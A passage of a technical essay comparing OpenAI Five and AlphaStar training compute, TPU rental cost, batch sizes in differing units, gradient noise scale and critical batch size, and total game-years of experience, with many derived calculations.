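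Another way to match the counts is to include the compute used to choose actions for both systems. OpenAI Five then comes to about 1,030 petaflop/s-days, using the convention of eight operations per parameter. AlphaStar comes to between 1,400 and 1,600 if its learners ran at 33% utilization, which is 1.3 to 1.5 times as much (derived: 1,366 ÷ 1,030 and 1,561 ÷ 1,030). Both ways of matching the counts reduce the multiple to about one and a half, and both depend on the same guess about the learners' utilization.

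DeepMind's league produced three players, one for each race, while OpenAI produced one. Dividing the 2,300 petaflop/s-days equally among the races gives about 780 each (derived: 2,342 ÷ 3), nearly the same as OpenAI Five's total even with the action-choosing devices included. The division is artificial, since each main agent learned partly by playing the other races, so nobody could have trained the Protoss agent in this league with a third of the compute.

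Rerun is arguably a better comparison for AlphaStar than OpenAI Five is. The final AlphaStar league, like Rerun, was a fresh run after a long period of development, and it reused no earlier training except the imitation of human games. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days. AlphaStar's learners used about eight times as much at 33% utilisation (derived: 1,171 ÷ 150) and more than twice as much at 10% (derived: 355 ÷ 150). Using Rerun instead of OpenAI Five changes the ratio by a factor of five (derived: 770 ÷ 150), about as much as the full range of utilisations in the table does.

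### The $3.2 million estimate

DeepMind did not publish a cost. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* calculated one from Google's rental price at the time, $8 an hour for a TPU v3. Renting 384 devices for 44 days at that price comes to $3,244,032 (384 × $8 × 24 hours × 44 days). The article once calls the devices "chips", but it also says each has eight cores, so it applied the price to the right unit.

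This calculation doesn't need a utilisation figure, because a customer pays for an idle TPU as well as a busy one, so it is more reliable than any estimate of the number of operations in AlphaStar's training. However, it covers only TPU rental. It leaves out the processors that ran the matches, which were used for about 53 million core-hours (derived: 50,400 cores × 24 × 44). Every cent per core-hour would add about $530,000. DeepMind used preemptible processors, which are cheaper to rent because the provider can take them back at short notice, but even at a low rate the matches would have added noticeably to the total.

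The estimate also omits the imitation training, the experiments, the earlier league and the developers' salaries. But DeepMind's parent company owned the TPUs, and The Register assumed that DeepMind got a steep discount. The $3.2 million is best read as the TPU rental an outsider would have paid to repeat the 44 days, given working code and a trained imitation network.

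## How large the batches were and what they counted

A batch is the experience averaged into one gradient update. Both laboratories published their batch sizes, so comparing them doesn't require an estimate of how busy the chips were. But the sizes must be in the same unit, because the same OpenAI Five batch is 184,320 or 14.7 million depending on what is counted.

### One batch in four units

An OpenAI Five timestep spans four game frames. The optimisers train on samples of 16 consecutive timesteps, about 2.1 seconds of play (derived from 16 × 0.133 seconds). The timesteps must be consecutive because training traces how information the LSTM stored at one step affected the network's later choices. OpenAI limited this tracing to 16 steps. Each timestep contains five single-hero observations, one for each copy of the network.

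At the run's peak, Berner and colleagues had 1,536 optimiser GPUs, each processing 120 samples per update:

120 samples × 16 timesteps × 1,536 GPUs = 2,949,120 timesteps

| Unit | Size of this batch |
|---|---|
| 16-step samples | 184,320 (derived: 120 × 1,536) |
| Timesteps | 2,949,120 |
| Game frames | 11,796,480 (derived: × 4) |
| Single-hero observations | 14,745,600 (derived: × 5) |

Timesteps are the most useful of the four. Counting game frames includes the three in every four on which the agent made no decision. Counting each hero separately multiplies the total by five, but the five observations are nearly identical because teammates share what they see. The heroes take different actions, so the extra data has some value, but it doesn't amount to five times as much experience.

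Counting samples has a different drawback, because the total depends on where the engineers cut the recording. Some evidence from language models suggests that the cut matters little. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) varied the number of text sequences in a batch and their length. They found that the largest useful batch depended mainly on the total number of tokens, so they reported batch sizes in tokens, which are equivalent to timesteps in a game.

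### "2 million frames every 2 seconds"

The best-known description of OpenAI Five's batches is in the abstract of its paper, where Berner and colleagues write that the system learned from "batches of approximately 2 million frames every 2 seconds". These "frames" are timesteps, because 2 million game frames would be only 500,000 timesteps (derived: 2 million ÷ 4 game frames per timestep), about half the smallest batch OpenAI used in the run. A footnote in the paper also uses "frames" to mean timesteps, describing a sample as 16 frames.

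The figure of two seconds per update is also about right. Between 7 and 28 November 2018 the run advanced by 24,267 iterations of 32 updates each, or one update every 2.3 seconds (derived: 21 × 86,400 ÷ (24,267 × 32)). In the first seven weeks, when the network was much smaller, an update took 1.6 seconds on average (derived: 48 × 86,400 ÷ (81,820 × 32)). Both averages include any pauses in training, so the updates themselves may have been slightly faster.

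### The published batch sizes

The first two rows of this table come from OpenAI's June 2018 post introducing OpenAI Five, and the rest come from Berner and colleagues.

| System | Batch size, in the published unit | Batches a minute | Optimiser GPUs | Game time in one batch (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1v1 bot, 2017 | 8,388,608 observations | about 20 | 256 | 233 hours |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 version | 1,048,576 observations | about 60 | 256 | 39 hours |
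| OpenAI Five, the run that beat OG | 983,040 to 3,145,728 timesteps | about 26 in November 2018 (derived: 60 ÷ 2.3) | 480 to 1,536 | 36 to 117 hours |
| Rerun | 983,040 timesteps | about 29 (derived: 60 ÷ 2.1) | 512 | 36 hours |
| Baseline for OpenAI's small-scale experiments | 122,880 timesteps | — | 64 | 4.6 hours |

The last column is the batch size divided by the number of observations per second of play, which was 10 for the 1v1 bot and 7.5 for the rest. The top of the range for the main run is slightly above the 2,949,120 calculated earlier because OpenAI sometimes put 128 samples on each GPU instead of 120 (derived: 128 × 16 × 1,536 = 3,145,728).

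OpenAI's June post did not define an "observation". The 1v1 bot controlled only one hero, so the meaning is clear there, but for OpenAI Five the word could mean one hero's view or the whole team's. The post's other figures suggest the team's. The system was playing 180 years of Dota a day, which produces about 493,000 timesteps a second (derived: 180 × 365 × 7.5), and its optimisers were processing about 1,049,000 observations a second. If an observation is a team timestep, the optimisers used each one about twice. If it is a single hero's view, they used each one 0.4 times on average and left most of the data unused (derived: 1,049,000 ÷ (493,000 × 5)). In the run that followed, the ratio of data used to data produced stayed between 0.8 and 2.7, which fits only the team reading. The June figure can therefore be compared directly with the later ones.

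Batch size did not grow steadily over the project. The 1v1 bot had the largest nominal batch, though it played a far simpler game on a restricted part of the map. Its batch was eight times that of the first five-hero system and 2.7 times the largest that OpenAI Five used (derived: 8,388,608 ÷ 3,145,728). Rerun, the strongest agent, trained throughout on batches at the bottom of OpenAI Five's range.

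The 1v1 bot's lead in batch size depends partly on the unit used. In single-hero observations, OpenAI Five's largest batch was 15.7 million (derived: 3,145,728 × 5), nearly twice the 1v1 bot's. The June 2018 version's batch also held more data than the 1v1 bot's, about 39 gigabytes compared with 28 (derived: batch size × observation size), because each observation took up about 36.8 kilobytes instead of 3.3.

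Irpan, reacting to the June announcement, called the batch one of the largest he had seen. He thought it might take less memory than a large batch of images, because a single 256 × 256-pixel image takes about 200,000 bytes. But at OpenAI's figure of 36.8 kilobytes per observation, the batch held as much data as 193,000 such images (derived: 38.6 gigabytes ÷ 200,000 bytes). The largest batch that McCandlish and colleagues cite for ImageNet, the standard image-recognition dataset, was 64,000 images.

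One published batch size does not fit the table. McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI's Dota team, reported in December 2018 that the team was using batches of more than 8 million for the five-hero game, over twice the maximum that Berner and colleagues later gave. The unit is unclear, because their table is labelled "per frame" but its caption says that batches for games are in observations. If they counted game frames, 8 million is 2 million timesteps, and if they counted each hero separately, it is 1.6 million (derived: 8 million ÷ 4 and ÷ 5). Both are within OpenAI Five's range. The figure may also be the 1v1 bot's 8,388,608, carried over and rounded. Neither paper has enough detail to tell which explanation is right, so the figure is poor evidence that OpenAI Five ever trained on batches of 8 million timesteps.

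### Why the batch followed the number of GPUs

OpenAI did not choose these batch sizes by looking for the best value. Berner and colleagues put as many samples on each optimiser GPU as its memory would hold, which was 120 in their final setup. A GPU needs this memory because it has to keep the network's intermediate results for every timestep until it has worked backward through them to get the gradient. With each GPU full, the only way to enlarge the batch was to add GPUs:

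batch size in timesteps = GPUs × samples per GPU × 16

According to Berner and colleagues, the batch size changed many times during the run "as more or less compute resources became available". The number of samples per GPU stayed between 120 and 128 throughout, so the changes came mostly from the number of GPUs, which varied by a factor of 3.2 (derived: 1,536 ÷ 480). The bottom of the range fits the formula, since 480 GPUs with 128 samples each and 512 GPUs with 120 each both come to 983,040 timesteps.

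The batch per GPU shrank as the observations and the network grew. The 1v1 bot and the June 2018 version each used 256 GPUs, but the bot trained on 32,768 observations per GPU and the June version on 4,096 (derived: batch size ÷ 256). OpenAI Five's final setup had 1,920 timesteps per GPU (derived: 120 × 16). This decline is consistent with a memory limit, but OpenAI described such a limit only for the final system, and the GPU models also changed.

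To double the batch size without training twice on the same play, OpenAI had to double both the optimisers and the machines that ran the games and chose the actions. Changes in batch size therefore mostly reflect how many machines the project had. OpenAI separately tested whether larger batches helped, and found that they sped up training, but by a smaller factor than the increase in hardware.

### AlphaStar's 512 sequences

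AlphaStar's published batch size of 512 is a number of sequences, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI Five's batch sizes in the millions. Each sequence is a run of consecutive steps, like OpenAI's samples. Each core in a 128-core learner processed four sequences per update (4 × 128 = 512).

The AlphaStar article does not give the length of a sequence and leaves the details of the algorithm to supplementary pseudocode. The available figure, 64, is second-hand. It comes from the table of settings in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a small re-implementation built from the article and the pseudocode. At that length, a batch of 512 sequences would contain 32,768 steps (derived: 512 × 64). *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), DeepMind's later paper on learning StarCraft from recorded matches, also defines the data in an update as the number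 of sequences times their length.

The figure of 64 may be unreliable, because Liu and colleagues make mistakes elsewhere. They credit AlphaStar with 128,000 CPU cores, which is OpenAI's figure from June 2018 and more than twice what DeepMind's description implies. Their table also gives 64 as the maximum number of units and buildings in AlphaStar's observation and 512 as the maximum it can select. The true maximum for the observation is 512, so they may have swapped the two rows.

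Unless DeepMind trained on sequences longer than a typical match, AlphaStar's batch was smaller than any that OpenAI Five used in the run that beat OG. To match Rerun's 983,040 timesteps, each of AlphaStar's 512 sequences would have to contain 1,920 steps (983,040 ÷ 512). AlphaStar makes about 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute game.

The papers also use similar terms for different things. Vinyals and colleagues use "time-step" for a 45-millisecond game tick and "agent step" for a decision, which may span several ticks. An AlphaStar agent step therefore corresponds to an OpenAI Five timestep, and an AlphaStar time-step to a Dota game frame. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, "frames" are observations, as they are in OpenAI's abstract.

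### What a fair comparison needs

Rerun's published batch size counts timesteps (983,040) and AlphaStar's counts sequences (512), so the ratio of 1,920 between them is meaningless. Assuming 64 steps per sequence, AlphaStar's batch holds 32,768 steps, and Rerun's is 30 times as large (derived: 983,040 ÷ 32,768). AlphaStar's steps are longer, averaging 370 milliseconds against 133, so the ratio in game time is about 11. Everything in the AlphaStar column below except the 512 sequences and the 16 devices assumes the same sequence length of 64, and all the totals are derived.

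| | Rerun | OpenAI Five at its largest | AlphaStar, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples or sequences per update | 61,440 | 196,608 | 512 |
| Steps in each | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Steps per update | 983,040 | 3,145,728 | 32,768 |
| Game time per update | 36 hours | 117 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Devices computing the gradient | 512 GPUs | 1,536 GPUs | 16 TPU v3 devices |
| Steps per device | 1,920 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

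As the last row shows, each device handled about the same number of steps in all three cases, so nearly all of the difference in batch size comes from how many devices trained one network. OpenAI used all its optimisers to train a single network. DeepMind divided 192 learner devices among 12 agents, and each agent's updates used only its own games. The 12 batches total 393,216 steps (derived: 12 × 32,768), but this is not AlphaStar's batch size, because no network learned from an average over all of them.

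Despite its smaller batches, AlphaStar's league processed about 600,000 steps a second (derived: 50,000 per learner × 12 learners), compared with about 468,000 for Rerun's optimisers (derived: 983,040 ÷ 2.1). Each AlphaStar agent updated more often, about 1.5 times a second if its sequences had 64 steps (derived: 50,000 ÷ 32,768), compared with once every 2.1 seconds for Rerun.

A fair comparison of batch sizes would therefore measure both batches in steps or game time, count the data used in one update of one network, and take AlphaStar's sequence length from DeepMind's own pseudocode. It would show which batch was bigger, but not whether either was large for its game. That depends on how much the gradient varies between samples of play, which McCandlish and colleagues measured for Dota 2 but not for StarCraft II.

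## Why batches of millions of timesteps shortened training

A gradient computed from recorded play is an estimate, and a larger batch makes it more accurate. The added accuracy helps more when the gradient varies more from one piece of play to the next. McCandlish and colleagues summarised this variation in one number, the gradient noise scale, which estimates the largest batch that still speeds up training efficiently. They measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for five-against-five Dota 2. OpenAI's later experiment with batch size suggested about 270,000 timesteps. However, OpenAI did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size, so the experiment could have produced the same result even if the true value were far higher.

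### From noisy gradients to a useful batch size

Let *G* be the true gradient, averaged over all the play the current network could generate. Gradients from single examples vary around *G* with covariance matrix Σ. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the gradient's variance summed over all the network's parameters. Averaging *B* independent examples keeps the expected gradient at *G* and reduces this total variance to tr(Σ)/*B*.

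The next step is to work out how much one update improves the network. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, and near the current parameters McCandlish and colleagues approximate it by its slope and its curvature. The curvature is held in a matrix *H*, the Hessian. After an update with step size ε, the expected loss is

current loss − ε|*G*|² + ½ε² ( *G*<sup>T</sup>*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B* )

The second term is the gain from moving downhill. The third is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse, so a noisy gradient calls for a smaller step. With the best possible step size, the result is

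best improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ *B*)

The maximum is what a noise-free gradient would achieve, and the noise scale is tr(*H*Σ) ÷ *G*<sup>T</sup>*HG*. Computing *H* for a large network is expensive, so McCandlish and colleagues usually assume that the curvature is the same in every direction. *H* then cancels, leaving the simple noise scale:

tr(Σ) ÷ |*G*|²

The gradient noise scale is the variance of the gradient relative to its squared size. A batch one-tenth of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum improvement per update, a batch equal to it achieves 50%, and a batch ten times as large achieves 91% (derived from 1 ÷ 11, 1 ÷ 2 and 1 ÷ 1.1). The first tenfold increase makes each update 5.5 times as effective, and the second adds a further factor of only 1.8.

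The simple noise scale takes almost no extra computation to measure when many machines share a batch. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is |*G*|² + tr(Σ)/*B*. Measuring the squared length on each machine and again after averaging the gradients gives two equations, which can be solved for |*G*|² and tr(Σ).

Recent experiments support the 1/*B* rule in reinforcement learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model with PPO on batches of 256 to 4,096 responses. If noise dominates the gradient, its length should fall as *B* to the power −0.5. They measured an exponent of −0.47 for batches of up to 2,048 responses. At 4,096 responses, the decline flattened and the model began to learn less from each response.

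### Trading updates for data

The same formula shows what a larger batch costs. Suppose the noise scale stays constant during training. The number of updates needed to reach a given skill is then *S* = *S*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + noise scale ÷ *B*), where *S*<sub>min</sub> is the number needed with noise-free gradients. The data used is *E* = *B* × *S*, which works out to *E*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + *B* ÷ noise scale), where *E*<sub>min</sub> is the least data that could suffice. The two fractions are reciprocals, so

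(*S*/*S*<sub>min</sub> − 1)(*E*/*E*<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as *E*<sub>min</sub> ÷ *S*<sub>min</sub>. They measure it by training many times at different batch sizes and fitting this curve to the results. Their theory predicts that the critical batch size roughly equals the noise scale, which they can measure in a single run.

| Batch size relative to the critical batch | Updates, relative to the minimum (derived) | Data, relative to the minimum (derived) |
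|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

OpenAI enlarged its batches by adding machines, so the updates column roughly tracks training time and the data column roughly tracks cost. Doubling the machines nearly halves training time at little extra cost when the batch is below the critical size, but it nearly doubles the cost and saves almost no time when the batch is far above that size.

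### Why Dota gradients are noisy

When a Dota team wins a fight, the reward depends on thousands of earlier decisions by ten heroes and on the game's randomness. Training gives some credit to every recent action, including those that made no difference. These errors cancel out only over many games. McCandlish and colleagues therefore expected more noise in tasks with long time horizons or rare rewards.

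In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) worked out how the noise can grow with the length of a task. They considered the simplest gradient estimate, which multiplies the final reward by a sum of terms, one for each action. If the reward is bounded, the variance of this estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. The noise scale does too, provided the true gradient does not shrink.

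In two simulated control tasks, the measured noise scale rose as episodes were lengthened 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200. In Pendulum, where the agent balances a rod, it rose from 13 to 533 episodes, a 41-fold increase (derived). In HalfCheetah, where the agent makes a two-legged robot run, it rose from 144 to 4,032 episodes, a 28-fold increase (derived). HalfCheetah, the more complicated of the two, had the larger noise scale at every episode length.

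Variety has a similar effect. One-against-one Dota uses a restricted part of the map and fixed abilities, while the five-against-five game uses the whole map and many combinations of heroes. One example from the larger game is therefore less useful for deciding what to do in the next. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that this variety was why the larger game had the higher noise scale.

OpenAI reduced the noise by rewarding intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, so that useful actions earned credit sooner. It also used the network's estimate of future reward in place of most of the distant outcomes. A setting of 0.95 in this calculation gave most of the weight to rewards within about 20 timesteps, or 2.7 seconds (derived: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), and 20 × 0.133). If the estimate is wrong, however, it biases the gradient, which then points in a slightly wrong direction. Wei and colleagues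 note that a larger batch averages out noise but does not remove this bias.

### The noise scale in Dota 2

McCandlish and colleagues measured the noise scale in tasks ranging from digit recognition to Dota. These are some of their results, in images for ImageNet and observations for the games:

| Task | Critical batch, early | Critical batch, whole run | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average |
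|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota, five against five | not measured | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 100,000 | 24,000,000 |

The noise scale rises during training because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves, while the variation between examples stays about the same. In the five-against-five game, the noise scale started at 100,000 and averaged 24 million over the run. The paper's text gives a more cautious figure, at least 10 million.

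The entry of "over 8,000,000" for the critical batch is weak evidence. McCandlish and colleagues lacked the resources to run the five-against-five game at many batch sizes, so they never measured its trade-off curve. They used the Dota team's batch size as a lower bound, but a team can train with a batch larger than the critical one, as probably happened with the one-against-one bot of 2017. That bot's batch of 8.4 million was 2.8 times the measured critical batch for its game. If the measurement applies to that run, the bot needed 3.8 times the minimum data and 1.4 times the minimum number of updates (derived as 1 + 2.8 and 1 + 1 ÷ 2.8).

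The one-against-one results also show that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size only roughly. The critical batch over the whole run was ten times the average noise scale, while for ImageNet it was half. McCandlish and colleagues found that this ratio varied by about a factor of ten across all their tasks, and they could not explain why. The prediction is accurate enough to show that Dota can use far larger batches than Atari, but not to choose between one million and five million timesteps.

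### Assumptions behind the prediction

McCandlish and colleagues list six caveats to their formula. The most important for Dota is that the formula assumes the best learning rate, which controls the step size, at every batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and so allows a larger step. Keeping the step the same wastes some of that added accuracy.

The measured noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 mid-run, the noise scale rose 16-fold, then fell back when they restored the settings. A learning rate that is too low therefore inflates the measured noise scale. They say they used well-tuned learning rates, but they could not run their usual search over batch sizes for five-against-five Dota, so it is less certain that the learning rate behind the 24 million figure was well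 tuned.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent and, for the simple noise scale, equal curvature in all directions. OpenAI Five used Adam, an update rule that rescales each parameter's gradient by its typical size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the noise scale is reliable under these conditions and tests it on OLMo, a family of open language models trained with Adam.

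Merrill and colleagues trained copies from saved checkpoints at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one that did not noticeably worsen the loss. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens (derived: 4,096 × 4,096 tokens). The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude and, for the larger of the two models, did not follow the same trend. They chose their threshold for a noticeable loss increase arbitrarily, so their exact values are debatable, but they conclude that the noise scale is an unreliable substitute for measuring the critical batch size directly.

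McCandlish and colleagues also predicted that the noise scale would depend on how well a network performs rather than on how many parameters it has, and this prediction has held up better. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of noise-scale measurements for vision, language and image-generation models, shows roughly the same values across model sizes at equal loss. If this carries over to Dota, doubling the width of OpenAI Five's LSTM would not in itself have called for larger batches.

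### OpenAI's experiment

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of batch size directly on the five-against-five game. Full-scale runs were too expensive, so they trained for about a week at one-eighth of Rerun's scale, with a baseline batch of 122,880 timesteps. As in the main run, they enlarged the batch by adding machines of every kind, so a larger batch contained more new gameplay.

They measured speed by counting versions, the parameter sets that the optimisers publish every 32 updates:

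speedup = versions the baseline needs to reach a TrueSkill level ÷ versions the other run needs

OpenAI measured speedups at TrueSkill levels of 100, 125, 150 and 175. For comparison, a hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. To see how much results varied by chance, OpenAI ran the baseline four times with identical settings. The runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points. Repeating every experiment was impractical, so OpenAI used this spread to estimate the uncertainty of each speedup.

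Larger batches sped up training throughout the range OpenAI tested. With Rerun's batch size of 983,040 timesteps, eight times the baseline, training reached TrueSkill 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Perfectly efficient scaling would have made it 8 times as fast. The larger batch therefore used about 3.2 times as much data to reach the same skill (derived from 8 ÷ 2.5).

Berner and colleagues concluded that Rerun, which took two months, might have taken five with the smaller batch. On that estimate, the slower run would have needed about 47 petaflop/s-days instead of 150 (derived: 150 ÷ 3.2). OpenAI would have used an extra 103 petaflop/s-days to finish three months sooner. Berner and colleagues suspected that the smaller batch would have taken longer than five months, because larger batches helped more as the agents became more skilled.

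### What a speedup of 2.5 implies

The trade-off formula turns this speedup into an estimate of the critical batch, *C*. The number of updates is proportional to 1 + *C* ÷ *B*, so

(1 + *C* ÷ 122,880) ÷ (1 + *C* ÷ 983,040) = 2.5

The solution is *C* ≈ 268,000 timesteps (derived). By this estimate, the baseline batch was about half the critical size and Rerun's batch was nearly four times it. The estimate is sensitive to the speedup, which Berner and colleagues give only as "around 2.5x". A speedup of 2 would imply 164,000 timesteps, and 3 would imply 393,000 (both derived).

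Even the higher value is far below the average noise scale of 24 million. If 24 million had been the critical batch during the experiment, the eightfold increase should have been almost perfectly efficient:

| Critical batch assumed | Basis | Speedup from an eightfold batch (derived) | Extra data needed (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Noise scale early in training | 1.6 | 4.9 times |
| 268,000 | Fitted to OpenAI's experiment | 2.5 | 3.2 times |
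| 24,000,000 | Average noise scale over the run | 7.7 | 1.04 times |

Much of the discrepancy may come from when OpenAI measured the speedup. The experiment covered only early training, when the noise scale was nearer 100,000 than 24 million. The implied critical batch of 268,000 is consistent with a noise scale that had started to rise, as is the larger speedup at higher skill levels. Based on the earlier paper, Berner and colleagues had hoped for a nearly perfect speedup even in early training, but that paper's early measurement for five-against-five Dota implies a speedup of only 1.6.

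Differences in units cannot account for much of the gap. McCandlish and colleagues did not make clear what they counted in the 24 million figure, or in the Dota batch size they reported. The figure equals 6 million timesteps if they counted game frames and 4.8 million if they counted each hero separately. Both are still about 20 times the implied critical batch (derived: 6 million ÷ 268,000 = 22, and 4.8 million ÷ 268,000 = 18).

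The learning rate is a more serious problem. OpenAI kept it the same at every batch size because tuning it separately would have cost too much. A second set of experiments by Li and colleagues at Tencent, whose PPO results appear above, shows how much this can matter. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that judges each response against other responses to the same problem. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses, the model needed 67% more data to reach its target if the learning rate stayed the same, but no more data if they multiplied the rate by the square root of two.

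Putting that second result into the trade-off formula gives a critical batch of about 512 responses (derived: (2 − 1.67) × 1,024 ÷ (1.67 − 1)). With adjusted learning rates, however, Li and colleagues found no loss of efficiency up to 8,192 responses, so the untuned test would have underestimated the critical batch by a factor of at least 16. The 67% is approximate because they checked performance only at intervals, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the error.

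There is also a theoretical reason to expect a speedup close to 2.5 from OpenAI's experiment. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates, that size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so the useful part of each step grows in proportion to that square root. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation for rules like Adam. At a fixed learning rate, and ignoring curvature, it predicts that a batch eight times as large will speed up training by a factor of 2.8 (derived: √8). The prediction would be the same whether the critical batch was 5 million timesteps or 50 million.

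OpenAI's result is therefore poor evidence for a critical batch size of 270,000. A plausible explanation is that the noise scale was small at first, which reduced the speedup at the lowest skill levels, and that the fixed learning rate had become the main limit by TrueSkill 175. Separating the two effects would require repeating the experiment with the learning rate tuned for each batch size, and OpenAI did not publish such an experiment.

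### How the best batch changes during training

*Two Clocks* shows that the critical batch also depends on how the experimenter sets the learning rate. Li and colleagues trained a mathematical language model with GRPO, comparing batches of 512 and 4,096 responses and raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch. They estimated the critical batch with the same calculation used above for OpenAI's eightfold increase. It fell from about 9,300 responses to 1,900 as they raised the overall level of the learning rate tenfold, and it was always well below the noise scale. The larger batch took fewer but larger steps, so it lost more progress to curvature. A different learning rate could therefore have changed the estimate for OpenAI Five.

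The newer studies agree more closely that the best batch size grows during training. Merrill and colleagues started training a language model with a small batch and doubled it twice as the critical batch size rose. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates. In *Two Clocks*, Li and colleagues switched from batches of 512 responses to 4,096 or 8,192 partway through training and came close to the best result from any fixed batch size.

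*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) found that the noise scale also rose in Atari games as the agent's behaviour settled down. Park argues that a very accurate gradient is wasted early in training, because the agent will soon be playing differently and meeting different situations. Park therefore measured how often an update changed the agent's preferred action, and enlarged the batch as those changes became rarer. This improved scores, and large networks with large batches scored best. However, Park enlarged the batch by collecting longer stretches of play between updates, which also made the data older, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise.

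By this reasoning, Rerun's batch of 983,040 timesteps was too large at the start, but the waste was probably small. The baseline reached TrueSkill 175 within about a week, so at 2.5 times the speed Rerun would have reached it in about three of its 55 days (derived: 7 ÷ 2.5, if updates took equally long). Using 3.2 times the necessary data for three days would have wasted less than 4% of the run's compute (derived: 3 ÷ 55 × (1 − 1 ÷ 3.2)).

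The other 52 days matter much more, and no published experiment covers them. If the critical batch was about 24 million timesteps during those days, Rerun used 4% more data than the minimum, and OpenAI Five's largest batch would have used 13% more. If it stayed at 268,000, Rerun used 4.7 times the minimum, and OpenAI Five's largest batch would have used nearly 13 times (all derived from 1 + *B* ÷ critical batch). The rising noise scale and the growing speedup both make the first case more likely, in which OpenAI's large batches saved months and required little extra computation.

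## How much game experience each system used

OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota by the time it beat OG, according to OpenAI. DeepMind published no total for the version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster, but its description of the hardware implies about 1,100 years of StarCraft per agent, or about 2,200 on a less likely reading. The often-quoted figure of 200 years is for the first version of AlphaStar.

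### What a game-year counts

A game-year is one year on the game's own clock, added up over all the games running in parallel, regardless of how fast the machines run them. OpenAI ran its games at about half normal speed, so playing 250 game-years in a day took about 182,500 simultaneous games (derived from 250 × 365 × 2).

The table converts one game-year into other units. All its entries are derived from the 31.5 million seconds in a year.

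| One game-year equals | Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | StarCraft II (AlphaStar) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by one side | 237 million timesteps (× 7.5 a second) | 85 million steps (÷ 0.37 seconds) |
| Games | 11,700 (at 45 minutes each) | 52,600 (at 10 minutes each) |
| Hero-years for one team | 5 | does not apply |

The conversion to a number of games is the least precise, because training games may not last as long as typical human games. OpenAI Five's two wins against OG took 38 and 21 minutes.

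In June 2018, OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five played about 180 years of games a day, or about 900 hero-years, which count each hero's play separately. OpenAI's one-against-one bot of 2017 had played about 300 years a day, so it collected more game-years a day but only a third as many hero-years. Game-years are the better measure of varied play, since teammates see nearly the same things.

### OpenAI's totals

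The figure of 180 years a day describes the system on 6 June 2018, before OpenAI began training the version that beat OG. OpenAI reported that this later version had accumulated about 10,000 years of experience by the time of The International in August 2018 and about 45,000 by the OG match in April 2019, "for an average of 250 years of simulated experience per day".

OpenAI's average of 250 years a day evidently covers the 180 days of actual training that Berner and colleagues count, since 250 × 180 is exactly 45,000. Over the 287 calendar days to the OG match, the average is 157 years a day (derived). The total therefore probably omits play that OpenAI later discarded. If so, its machines simulated more than 45,000 years.

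### Checking the total against the training log

At 7.5 timesteps a second, 45,000 game-years contain about 1.06 × 10<sup>13</sup> timesteps. Berner and colleagues' log of surgeries shows that the run had reached about 220,000 iterations of 32 updates, or 7.04 million updates, shortly before the OG match. If the optimisers used each timestep once, dividing the timesteps by the updates gives an average batch of about 1.5 million timesteps, well within the published range of 0.98 to 3.15 million.

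The network controls both teams in a self-play game, so both can supply training data. Counting both would double the average batch to 3.0 million, which is barely within the range. However, 20% of games were against older versions. If OpenAI trained only on the current version's side of those games, each game supplied 1.8 teams' worth of data on average, and the average batch was 2.7 million (derived: 1.5 million × 1.8).

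Splitting the run at The International gives a sharper test. The log puts the run at roughly 88,000 iterations by then (interpolated between 84,432 on 18 August and 91,471 on 26 August). The other figures are derived as above:

| Period | Game-years | Updates | Average batch, one team's data | Average batch, both teams' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To The International | 10,000 | 2.8 million | 0.84 million | 1.7 million |
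| From then to the OG match | 35,000 | 4.2 million | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| Whole run | 45,000 | 7.0 million | 1.5 million | 3.0 million |

With one team's data, the early average of 0.84 million is below the smallest batch OpenAI used, probably because the optimisers were then training on each timestep more than once. In June 2018 they used each timestep about 2.1 times, which would raise the average to about 1.8 million (derived: 0.84 million × 2.1). The later average of 2.0 million is close to the 1.8 to 1.9 million implied by the compute total, which does not depend on the number of game-years.

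If each reported year of play included both teams' data, the later average batch would be 3.9 million, larger than any batch OpenAI used. That would be possible only if the optimisers had left about a fifth of the data unused and run at close to their largest batch size for nearly eight months. It is much more likely that each reported year includes only one team's data.

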